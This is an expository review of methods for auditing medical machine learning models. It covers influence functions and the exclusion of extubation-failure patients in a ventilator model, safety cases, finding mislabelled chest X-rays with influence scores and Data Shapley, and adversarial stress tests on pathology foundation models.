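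Three out of 15 also means little without the group's share of the training data. If the team added all 249 patients to the 1,839 training admissions in the 2021 paper, they made up about 12% of the total. A random draw of 15 would then contain 1.8 of them on average, and three or more about one time in four. This is a rough estimate because the model learns from hours, not admissions, and the papers don't give the group's share of the hours. Patients with a failed extubation may well have spent longer on the ventilator, which would increase their share and make three even less surprising. If each example is one hour, all three could also come from a single patient.

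Jia and colleagues already had both networks, so they could have compared A and B on every test patient and counted how often each recommended extubation too early and how often too late. This would have been better evidence because it would have answered their question directly, without influence scores.

### Leaving out the hard cases

The clinical reason for excluding these patients is stronger than the statistical one. In the 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues had already left them out, without an influence analysis, because a failed extubation may have been premature and its timing could mislead the model. This suspicion of label noise is sensible, but it applies mainly to the hours just before extubation. A patient whose extubation failed on the sixth day may have been correctly labelled as needing the ventilator on the first five. The team could have kept those earlier hours, or relabelled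 the last ones as not ready, instead of deleting the whole stay.

Before dividing the data into training, validation and test sets, the team in the 2021 study removed the patients whose extubation failed, so the AUC of 0.94 applies only to patients whose extubation succeeded. On a real ward, nobody knows in advance which patients will succeed, so the model would also give predictions for those who will fail, and for them a wrong "ready" is especially dangerous.

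They are not rare. The 249 made up about 9% of the 2,685 patients with usable records. Igarashi (2023), in the abstracts of the *42nd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, counted failures within 72 hours instead of 48 and found 128 among 1,203 extubated patients in the same database, or 11%. *An artificial intelligence system to predict the optimal timing for mechanical ventilation* reports a rate of 10 to 15% among intensive-care patients in the United States, even when doctors follow the recommended procedure. Excluding these patients from training may be right, but the test set should include them, with their results reported separately.

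*Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes* (Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to extract features from respiratory therapists' notes, then feeds them to a logistic regression that predicts extubation failure. Training such a model requires data that include the patients whom Jia and colleagues removed.

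### Why individual scores don't add up

Jia and colleagues scored training examples one at a time but made a decision about a whole group. Adding up the individual scores, the obvious way to score the group, can give a badly wrong estimate of the group's influence, even for a very simple model.

The model again predicts the average length of stay for everybody, but the training data are now ten stays: one of 14 days, five of 7 days, three of 3 days and one of 2 days. The average is 6 days. The influence function estimates that deleting a stay changes the prediction by a tenth of the distance between that stay and the average. The estimated fall is 0.8 days for the 14-day stay and 0.1 days for each 7-day stay, or 0.5 days for all five.

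| Deleted | Change according to the summed estimates | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-day stay | −0.8 | −0.89 |
| All five 7-day stays | −0.5 | −1.00 |

The estimate for the single stay is about right, but the sum for the group is only half of the true change. The ranking is also wrong, because the group has a larger effect than the 14-day stay. Each estimate assumes that the other nine stays remain in the data and limit how far the average moves. Removing all five 7-day stays at once leaves only five stays to do this.

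In a model with many parameters, a small group of patients can have the same problem if it supplies most of the evidence about one feature, as the four children did in the readmission data. Koh and colleagues describe a cluster of similar patients in which removing any one would have little effect on the model, because the others would remain, but removing all of them would change it a great deal.

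Koh and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on five datasets, including the diabetes readmission data. They retrained logistic regressions without various groups of training examples and compared the results with the summed scores. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and made many of them coherent, for instance by choosing patients who shared a feature value. The sums were often far from the true effects, usually too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. They had not expected this, proved that it need not hold in general, and could not fully explain why it held for their data.

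The finding is less reassuring for the ventilator study, for two reasons. First, the sums reliably underestimated the effect of removal only for groups whose removal made the test loss worse. Removing the patients with an extubation failure was supposed to improve the prediction, so a developer couldn't treat the sum as a cautious lower limit. Second, all of Koh and colleagues' models were logistic regressions. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2020) tried summed scores on a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits. The sums were too small and did not correlate significantly with the results of retraining.

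Basu and colleagues also developed a correction that accounts for how the members of a group affect one another. It helped considerably with logistic regression, especially for large or coherent groups, but only marginally with the neural network. For a network like the one in the ventilator study, retraining without the group is still the dependable test, and it takes little computation when there is only one group to try. Summed scores are more useful to a developer with hundreds of suspicious groups, who can use them to choose which few to retrain without.

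### Changing one patient until the prediction flips

To check robustness, Jia and colleagues used counterfactual examples. They generated them with DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a program that searches for altered versions of a patient. Jia describes the general form of such a search. If x is the patient's data, f the model and y the prediction the user wants, the program looks for the altered patient x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

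loss(f(x′), y) + d(x, x′)

The first term is large as long as the model gives the unwanted prediction, so it pushes x′ across the decision boundary. The second is the distance between the altered patient and the real one, so it keeps the changes small. The user can also hold constant features that nobody could change, such as age and gender. DiCE returns several examples that differ from one another, so that a doctor can pick the most practical one.

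The patient was a 78-year-old woman receiving pure oxygen. The model output 0.93, so it predicted that she should stay on the ventilator. The paper shows three examples and Jia's thesis adds a fourth. In the table, PEEP is the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath, and a breathing trial is a test in which the patient breathes with little or no help.

| Example | Changes | Number of changes | Output |
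|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PEEP 10 to 5, breathing rate 24 to 26, arterial oxygen pressure 124 to 108, breathing trial passed, new ventilator mode | 5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | PEEP 10 to 5, inspired oxygen 100% to 40%, airway pressure 14 to 10, heart rate 119 to 110, spontaneous breaths 0 to 24, sedation score −1 to 0, arterial oxygen pressure 124 to 118, breathing trial passed, new ventilator mode | 9 | 0.17 |
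| 3 | PEEP 10 to 5, oxygen saturation 98 to 96, tidal volume 541 to 560, breathing trial passed, new ventilator mode | 5 | 0.36 |
| 4 | PEEP 10 to 0, breathing rate 24 to 21, airway pressure 14 to 10, spontaneous breaths 0 to 21, sedation score −1 to 1, oxygen flow 5 to 10, new ventilator mode | 7 | 0.46 |

Jia and colleagues took the minimum of five changes as a sign of robustness. In the thesis, Jia compares this to the engineering principle that no single failure should be able to cause an accident. If changing one feature could flip a prediction, the model would have a single point of failure.

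But five changes is only an upper bound, and Jia's results suggest that some of the changes in the examples aren't needed. When Jia put the arterial oxygen pressure in example 2 back to its original value, the output only rose from 0.168 to 0.169, so eight changes would have worked just as well as nine. Some changes in example 3 also look unnecessary, such as the small drop in oxygen saturation. If that and the change in tidal volume don't matter, three changes would be enough: a lower PEEP, a passed breathing trial and a new ventilator mode. Nobody reports trying those three alone, or the breathing trial by itself.

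DiCE is also not the ideal tool for this purpose. Jia and colleagues write that closeness to the original patient matters most when counterfactual examples serve as a robustness check, but DiCE looks for variety as well, which can lead it away from the closest example. A simple exhaustive search is enough to test a claim about single points of failure. With 25 features, there are 25 ways to change one and 300 ways to change two, and a computer could quickly try a range of values for each. That would settle the claim for this patient, at least for the values it tried.

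The examples may reveal more about the model's errors than about its robustness. In examples 1, 3 and 4 the patient is still receiving pure oxygen, yet the model predicts that she is ready to have the tube removed. Doctors would normally want her to manage on much less oxygen first. An arterial oxygen pressure of 108 on pure oxygen, as in example 1, indicates badly impaired lungs. Perhaps no real patient in this condition would pass a breathing trial, in which case the example fails the requirement that counterfactuals be plausible. If one could, the model would be recommending a dangerous extubation, and the example would be closer to an adversarial one. Jia and colleagues don't discuss this, though an intensive-care doctor could have judged it from the table.

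The count also treats every changed prediction as a weakness. A passed breathing trial is a good reason to extubate, so a model that changed its prediction after one might be right. A change of ventilator mode is harder to interpret because doctors choose the mode, often as a step towards weaning. A model that relies on this change may partly be predicting what the doctors have already decided to do.

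### From results to a safety case

Jia and colleagues set out their safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing an argument as a tree. The main claim, or goal, is at the top: the model meets the safety requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". A strategy explains how to divide this goal into smaller ones, here by arguing phase by phase through the model's development. The division continues until each goal is small enough to be supported by a piece of evidence, called a solution. A diamond under a goal means that its argument is unfinished.

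| Goal | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None | Undeveloped |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | AUCs of six types of model | Supported |
| Model learning reflects the safety requirement | Influence scores for one test case | Partly supported |
| The software is technically valid | None | Undeveloped |
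| The model performs well | The same AUCs | Supported |
| The model is robust | Counterfactual examples for one patient | Partly supported |
| The model relies on clinically sensible features | Feature scores, medical literature and doctors' opinions | Supported |

The diagram makes the gaps easy to see. For model learning, Jia and colleagues say they would also need to justify the training settings. They would need to test many more patients to show robustness. In the goal directly above the counterfactual examples, they claim robustness only "for a specific instance".

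The notation can't show whether the evidence under a goal is good. Influence scores support the claim that the choice of trained model respects the safety requirement, but they are weak evidence for the exclusion. The exclusion is also a decision about data, and the goal about data is undeveloped, so the tree doesn't require anyone to argue that the remaining patients resemble those on a ward. Jia's thesis develops this goal, reporting for example that 40% of the patients were women, but for the patients with an extubation failure it refers back to the influence scores.

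Evidence for one goal can count against another. The feature scores support the last goal in the table because they rank inspired oxygen second among the 25 features, which matches a checklist doctors use for weaning. Ethnicity, gender and age score close to zero. But these scores are averages over the whole dataset, and the counterfactual examples show the model can predict extubation for a patient on pure oxygen. A reviewer who checked each branch separately could accept both and miss the conflict.

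The main goal also doesn't define "timely" numerically. Extubating an hour too early has different consequences from extubating an hour too late, but the AUC doesn't distinguish between these errors. A testable requirement would set a limit on premature predictions, including those for patients who later needed the tube again.

### What regulators ask about robustness

Jia and colleagues based their testing goals on a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed for machine-learning medical software and on guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The forum defines *verification* as objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements, and *validation* as objective evidence that it meets the requirements of its intended use. A model could pass verification and fail validation if nobody had specified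 the right requirements.

The team derived three objectives from these sources. The model must perform well. The software must be correctly built and give the same output for the same input. The output must be clinically meaningful where doctors will use it, which includes being robust. They define robustness here as the ability to tell the relevant conditions apart without relying too heavily on any one feature. This is narrower than correct performance on new patients or in new hospitals. A model could spread its reliance over all 25 features and still fail in a hospital with different ventilators. Elsewhere in the paper they describe robustness as stability under small changes in the input, which is different from both. Counterfactual examples bear on both of the paper's definitions but can't show how the model would do in another hospital.

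The FDA's proposal covered a product's whole life, so a developer would also have to check after release whether the assumptions behind the original evidence still held. For the ventilator model, this could mean tracking how often patients need the tube again after the model has classified them as ready. Jia and colleagues found that the proposal gave useful objectives but little detail on how to meet them, and offered their examples as one way to supply the evidence.

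Safety cases were already part of medical product regulation. Jia's thesis cites the FDA, which asks for one in its rules on infusion pumps, devices that deliver drugs at a controlled rate. In Britain, an NHS Digital standard treats safety cases as good practice for health software. But Jia and colleagues state that their evidence is not enough to justify using the ventilator model on patients, and that a model like this will often need clinical trials before a regulator can approve it.

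## Chest X-rays: finding wrong labels among influential training images

Jia and colleagues suspected that some of their ventilator labels were misleading, but they couldn't go back and extubate a patient at a different hour to check. An X-ray label is easier to check because a radiologist can reread the image, but someone has to choose which of many thousands of images to reread. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested whether influence scores could be used to choose them.

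### Changing one in five positive labels

They used CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, keeping one scan per patient and leaving out images with uncertain or missing labels for pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. They changed 20% of the positive labels to negative, then trained a ResNet18, an image network with 11 million parameters, to detect the condition from the altered data. For each training image, they computed the influence score derived in the readmission case on every test image that the model had misclassified. They then ranked the training images by average score, with those that contributed most to the model's errors at the top.

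They had first tried the method on handwritten digits. They took 5,842 fours and 5,949 nines, relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, and trained a small network with three convolutional layers. At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the relabelled nines and only 0.4% of the other digits. That is about 1,070 wrong labels and 40 false alarms, so about 96% of the flagged digits were mislabelled.

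The relabelled X-rays again tended to score higher, but many of the other X-rays also scored high, and the separation between the two groups was much weaker. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have fully learned the complex structures in the X-rays and that their approximation of the Hessian was too crude.

Even this weaker result comes from a fairly easy test, because the labels to flip were chosen at random. Real errors probably cluster in difficult images, such as those where the radiologist overlooked a small effusion. The network may also fail to detect the effusion and predict the same wrong label. A training image whose label the network predicts confidently has almost no influence, so its score would not reveal the error.

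### Checking the claim about three in ten

Jørgensen and colleagues show the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified test X-ray, three of which had flipped labels. They consider this more than chance would produce, given that only 20% of the training images had flipped labels. But if that share is correct, ten images picked at random would include three or more with flipped labels about 32% of the time.

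The 20% figure also overstates the share of flipped images in the whole training set, and correcting it strengthens the paper's case. The researchers flipped only positive labels, so the true share is 20% of the fraction of images originally labeled positive. The paper doesn't report that fraction, but the researchers chose pleural effusion because its positive and negative cases were relatively balanced.

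| Positive labels before flipping | Flipped share of all images | Chance of three or more in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 7% |
| 60% | 12% | 11% |

With balanced classes, then, the result is suggestive but could still be luck.

All training images may be the wrong comparison group, though. In the logistic regression formula from the readmission case, a training example that resembles the test case is harmful if it has the opposite label, and the last layer of this network works similarly. If the test patient had an effusion that the model missed, most of the harmful images would have negative labels, whether those labels were right or wrong. With balanced classes, 10 of every 60 negative labels (17%) are flipped, so ten images drawn at random from this group would include three or more flipped ones about 22% of the time.

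The same problem affects the scores across the whole dataset. Jørgensen and colleagues compared the flipped images with all the others, including those labelled positive. If most of the model's errors were missed effusions, every negative label would tend to look harmful. Comparing the flipped images only with correctly labelled negatives would show how much the wrong label itself contributed.

This objection does not undermine the digit result. For one misclassified nine, the ten most harmful images all had flipped labels. About 17% of the images labelled as fours had flipped labels, so the probability that ten of them picked at random would all be mislabelled is about one in 50 million.

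### Why the scores get worse in deep networks

Deep networks do not meet the assumptions behind the influence function, as noted in the readmission case. Their loss is non-convex, with many minima, and training from a different starting point may lead to a different minimum. The curvature may also be zero or negative in some directions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the formula is then undefined.

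Training is usually incomplete as well. Jørgensen and colleagues stopped training early, a common way to prevent a network from memorising its training data, so the gradient was not zero. If a developer deletes an image and resumes training, the network changes partly because of the deletion and partly because it has trained for longer.

Developers often deal with this by replacing the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. For common losses, this matrix never has negative curvature, so adding a small positive constant λ to its diagonal guarantees that it has an inverse. This addition is called *damping*.

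For a ResNet18 this matrix is still far too large to invert, so developers approximate it further. The *diagonal approximation*, which Jørgensen and colleagues used for the digits, keeps one number per parameter and ignores how the parameters interact. This can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a two-parameter model has a Hessian with 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, the test image has the gradient (1, 0), and a training image has the gradient (1, 3). The training image's influence score is +0.33 (harmful) with the full Hessian but −0.5 (helpful) with only the diagonal.

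For the X-rays they computed the full Hessian of only the last layer, a simple classifier that uses the features computed by the earlier layers. This avoids much of the trouble with non-convexity, but the scores then show how an image affects the last layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. The scores therefore miss any effect of wrong labels on how the earlier layers represent an effusion. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, call the restriction to particular layers an ad hoc choice. They found that some layers of an image-generating model were far better than others for tracing its outputs to training images, though we can't infer from this which layers of an X-ray classifier would work best.

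*EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) covers all the layers but treats each one separately. A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs has 250,000 parameters, so its block of the Hessian would have 62.5 billion entries. K-FAC, the simpler version, replaces that block with two matrices of 250,000 entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Combining them assumes that inputs and gradients are independent. EK-FAC keeps the directions of curvature from K-FAC but measures the curvature along each one from the data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

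Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much these simplifications reduce the quality of influence scores. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits, retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of those images, and checked how well the scores predicted the results. More accurate curvature generally gave better scores. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by separate blocks for each layer, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Deeper networks had worse scores with every method. Replacing the full Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the total loss in quality between the full Hessian and K-FAC after 10 rounds of training, but only 5% after 1,000. This suggests that the choice of approximation matters more when training stops early. They didn't test the diagonal or last-layer versions, so it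 is unclear how much of the weak X-ray result comes from using only the last layer.

### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the effects of retraining in networks of increasing size. For each test image, they took the 40 most influential training images, deleted them one at a time, and continued training from the existing parameters. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects. All these networks used weight decay, a form of regularisation. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

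| Network | Digits, test image with the highest loss | Digits, test image with a median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The ResNet18 results are the most relevant to the X-ray experiment, and they are poor. Weight decay also mattered, raising the correlation from 0.51 to 0.97 in a tiny network trained on flower measurements, for which Basu and colleagues could compute the exact Hessian.

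Retraining a large network is itself a noisy way to check influence scores. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, then trained it for two extra rounds without deleting any. The loss on one test image fell by 0.68, and a change that large can easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the experiments and attributed part of the fragility to how researchers had evaluated the scores.

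Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, also found a poor match with retraining but concluded that retraining was the wrong comparison. They split the mismatch into five parts. Three arise because the formula describes a different procedure: it starts from the trained network instead of a random one, damping holds the parameters near their current values, and the network may not have finished training. The other two are real errors, one from extrapolating in a straight line and one from solving the equations approximately. In most of their networks, these two were at least ten times smaller than the first three.

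They then defined the quantity that the formula does estimate, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For a deleted image z, it gives the parameters θ that minimise

(average change in predictions) − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here θ̂ is the parameters when training stopped, whether or not they were at a minimum. The first term uses the Bregman divergence to measure how far the predictions on the training images have moved from those made with θ̂. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalises moving the parameters away from θ̂. The PBRF describes how the existing network would change if it partly forgot one image while keeping its other predictions nearly the same.

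For a ResNet-20 trained on digits, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.06 with the results of retraining from scratch, but 0.76 with the PBRF. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF around the influence formula's approximations and deleted only 20 images per network. It still gives a reason to expect influence scores to find wrong labels, because a network that has shifted its decision boundary to fit a wrong label should change noticeably when it no longer has to fit that image. But a developer who wants to know whether retraining would improve a model, as Jia and colleagues did with the ventilator data, still has to retrain it.

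The PBRF has since become a common reference. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates for groups by comparing them with the PBRF rather than with the results of retraining. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a response to the original method's poor performance.

Training is random, so two networks trained on the same images will differ. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how deleting an image changes the whole range of networks that training might produce. They show that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this change even when the loss isn't convex. In one small example, deleting a data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs. A wrong label on an X-ray could likewise affect how much diagnoses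 vary between runs, which comparison with a single retrained network wouldn't show.

Influential examples may not have the property a developer is looking for. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence scores would identify those sentences. On average the influential sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. Something similar may have happened with the X-rays, where the most harmful images included scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

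Influence scores poorly predict how retraining will change a deep network, as critics rightly say. This matters less when a radiologist will check the list of influential images anyway, because the useful measure is then how many wrong labels are near the top. By that measure, the scores worked very well on digits, but there is no convincing result yet for X-rays.

### Ranking images by their influence on themselves

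The average score in the X-ray experiment depends on which test images the model gets wrong, and on whether those images have correct labels. *Self-influence* needs no test images. It is the influence score of a training image on its own loss:

self-influence = −∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

With a suitable Hessian, this score is never positive, because giving an image more weight helps the model fit that image. Developers rank the images by the size of the score. A typical image has a small score because many similar images have the same label. Few similar images share a wrong label, so the model fits a mislabeled image much better when that image gets more weight.

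Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ranked the original handwritten digits in this way, without adding any errors. They judged 16 of the top 20 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. Some were threes that looked like eights, and one "2" was barely legible. This is good evidence that the method finds strange images, but weaker evidence that it finds wrong labels, because an ambiguous digit may have the label its writer intended.

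The five hospital stays from the readmission case show how a correct example can reach the top of the list. The model predicted 5 days for every patient, and the stays were 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 days. Their self-influence scores are −9, −4, −4, −1 and −64, so the 13-day stay ranks first only because it is long.

### Data Shapley

*Data Shapley* measures how much a training image improves the model when it joins different subsets of the other images. It comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings according to what each player contributes. Let n be the number of training images and V(S) the accuracy on a validation set of a model trained on the subset S. The value of image i is

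φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out image i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. The formula averages the gain in accuracy over all subsets of each size, then averages the results over the sizes. A negative Shapley value means that the image is harmful, which is the opposite of the sign convention for influence scores.

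Suppose a model has three training images, of which A and B are almost identical and correctly labeled, while C has a wrong label. The model's accuracy is 50% without training or with C alone, 80% with A, B or both, and 60% with C and at least one of the others. Leave-one-out retraining gives A a value of 0, because deleting A from the full set changes nothing while B is still there. B also gets 0 for the same reason, although deleting both would return accuracy to 50%. Data Shapley gives A and B 11.7 percentage points each and C −13.3. These values add up to 10 points, the total gain from training on all three images.

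With 2,000 images, there are far too many subsets to try them all. A common approximation, *TMC-Shapley*, shuffles the images, adds them to the training set one at a time, and records each change in accuracy. It stops a pass when more images would barely change the accuracy, then averages the changes over many shuffles. Each step still requires training a model, so the method suits small models best.

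### Removing low-value X-rays from ChestX-ray14

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, applied this to pneumonia in ChestX-ray14, whose labels come from a program that searched the radiologists' reports. They sampled 2,000 training images, of which 200 had a pneumonia label, along with 500 validation and 610 test images, about half of them labelled as pneumonia. An existing X-ray network, CheXNet, turned each image into 1,024 features, and a logistic regression predicted pneumonia from these, so they retrained only the logistic regression.

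About 41.5% of the training images had negative Shapley values. Tang and colleagues removed images starting with the lowest values, retraining the model after each 1% of the data was removed. Accuracy and recall on the test set rose, while precision, the share of pneumonia predictions that were correct, changed less. The researchers plot the improvement but don't state its size. Removing random images, or those with the lowest leave-one-out values, had little effect on accuracy or recall. Removing the images with the highest Shapley values made the model worse.

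Leave-one-out was a weak baseline in this test. Accuracy on 500 validation images can only change in steps of 0.2 percentage points, and deleting one training image in 2,000 often won't change it. Influence scores, which use the loss, could have distinguished between those images, but the study didn't include them.

Part of the later improvement may also have come from a change in the balance of labels. Only 10% of the training images had a pneumonia label, compared with half of the test images. Most of the pneumonia images had high values, so removing hundreds of low-value images would raise the share of pneumonia images in the training data. This could improve recall on a balanced test set even if every removed label was correct. The change in balance can't explain the effect of the first 100 removals, since 13 of those images had a pneumonia label. Removing random images labelled "no pneumonia"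 would have been a useful control.

The test labels came from the same report-searching program and presumably had similar errors, so the higher accuracy shows better agreement with those labels, but not necessarily better diagnosis.

The radiologists' check is stronger evidence. Three of them reread 300 images without seeing the labels or values, and Tang and colleagues took the majority opinion as correct.

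| Images | Wrong labels | Wrongly labelled pneumonia | Wrongly labelled no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest values | 65 | 13 | 52 |
| 100 chosen at random | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 100 with the highest values | 22 | 22 | 0 |

A reviewer who started at the bottom of the ranking would find more than three times as many errors as one who picked images at random.

Some of these errors are uncertain, because the ranking found difficult images as well as clear mistakes. The study's preprint, *Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value* (Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2020), reports that all three radiologists gave the same reading for 67 of the random images but only 28 of the low-value ones. They were unanimous on only 10 of the 52 images that the majority changed from "no pneumonia" to pneumonia.

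All 100 of the most valuable images were labeled as pneumonia, and 22 of those labels were wrong. The 22 mislabeled images all showed some abnormality, such as a mass or a cloudy area in the lung. The model had so few pneumonia cases to learn from that it apparently benefited from images that looked roughly like pneumonia. Wrongly labeled images can therefore have high values, and a search that starts with the lowest-valued images will miss them.

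### How a reviewer would use the ranking

The three rankings need different data and suit different situations.

| Ranking | What it needs | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average influence on test errors | Reliable test labels, gradients and an approximate Hessian | The model makes errors that the developer wants to trace |
| Self-influence | Gradients and an approximate Hessian | No reliable test set exists yet |
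| Data Shapley | Reliable validation labels and many training runs | A small model, or a simple classifier on fixed features |

A reviewer would take as many images from the suspicious end of the ranking as the radiologists have time to read and mix in some random ones. The radiologists shouldn't know which are which, or they may start to expect errors. The random images show how common wrong labels are in the whole dataset, and therefore whether they are more common among the suspicious images.

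Correcting a label is often better than deleting the image. If the majority was right about the 52 missed pneumonias in the Shapley study, relabelling them would have added about a quarter to the 200 pneumonia images in the training set. Tang and colleagues removed images but did not report retraining with corrected labels, and Jørgensen and colleagues did neither. After either correction or deletion, the retrained model needs a test set whose labels radiologists have checked separately.

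The main reason not to delete flagged images automatically is that some are rare but correctly labelled. When a patient is lying down, the fluid of a pleural effusion spreads out behind the lung instead of collecting at the bottom. If nearly all the effusions in the training data come from upright patients, the network may give an effusion in a patient lying down a low probability. The image's loss and gradient will then be large, as they would be for a healthy patient wrongly labelled positive. Influence scores and self-influence can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Data Shapley can give the rare image a high value, but only if the validation set contains similar patients. Otherwise the image may rank near the bottom, among the mislabelled ones. A radiologist who recognises the effusion should keep the image and ask for more like it, because deleting it could raise the model's average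 accuracy while making the model worse for patients too ill to stand.

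## Pathology images: adversarial examples as a stress test

Adversarial examples are a way to find errors, while influence scores help to explain errors already found. A developer searches for adversarial versions of many test images and measures how far accuracy falls. Several groups have tested pathology models this way. Others have tested many of the same models on the ordinary differences between hospitals' slides, so we can check whether the two kinds of test give similar results.

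### Searching for the most damaging change

Let x be an image, y its correct diagnosis and δ the change to the image. The developer sets a limit ε on the size of the change and looks for the δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

The search for an adversarial example limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any pixel value. It keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to lower it.

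The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function reduces each of its components to +1 or −1. Every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the feverish patient in the pneumonia example, FGSM with ε = 1 would lower both measurements by 1, putting her exactly on the decision boundary.

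*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step carries a pixel past the limit, PGD moves it back to the limit. With a straight boundary and enough steps, the two methods end in the same place, but with a curved one they may not. Suppose a tumour classifier uses two features of an image, a and b, and computes

score = a + b² − 0.5

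A positive score means tumour. The image shows a tumour and has features a = 1 and b = 0.2. Each feature may change by up to 1.

| Step | a | b | Score | Probability of tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 63% |
| FGSM, one step of 1 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.14 | 53% |
| PGD, first step of 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.14 | 53% |
| PGD, second step | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.26 | 44% |
| PGD, third step | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.46 | 39% |

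At the start, lowering b lowers the score, so FGSM lowers b by the full 1. This takes b past 0, where b² is smallest, and the prediction doesn't change. PGD recalculates the direction at each step, so it can adjust when the direction changes, and it flips the prediction on its second step. Its third step would take a to −0.2, which is below the limit of 0, so PGD sets a to 0. A developer who had tried only FGSM would have missed the flip.

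Such a search has far more values to change in an image than when there are only two features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a classifier gives each number a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 1.5, enough to flip many predictions. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.004.

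### Early tests on medical images

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers that look for cancer on CT scans, mammograms and MRI scans. Changes too small to see made them misclassify scans most of the time. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that a change of 0.004 (about one brightness level out of 255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1) can cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. On a yes-or-no question, 6% accuracy is much worse than guessing, and poor image quality alone wouldn't normally produce it.

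Those attacks can tailor the change to each image, whereas a *universal perturbation* is one fixed pattern that disrupts a model on most images. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* describes patterns that changed the predictions of the image network Inception V3 for about 82% of chest X-rays and 70% of retinal scans.

### One noise pattern and seven pathology models

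Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, usually stained with haematoxylin and eosin. A digital slide is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into small square patches. A *pathology foundation model* is a large network trained on millions of tissue images that aren't labelled with diagnoses. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train a small classifier on these features for a particular task. Many classifiers may depend on the same foundation model and therefore share its weaknesses.

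Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested whether adding one pattern to images could disrupt several pathology foundation models. Their main data were 100,000 patches of colorectal tissue from 86 slides, in nine classes such as tumour, muscle and fat. They made the pattern using 900 of the patches and a single model, UNI2-h, and changed no colour value by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. They designed it to make the model's features for the altered patches as different as possible from those for the originals, rather than to produce a particular wrong diagnosis.

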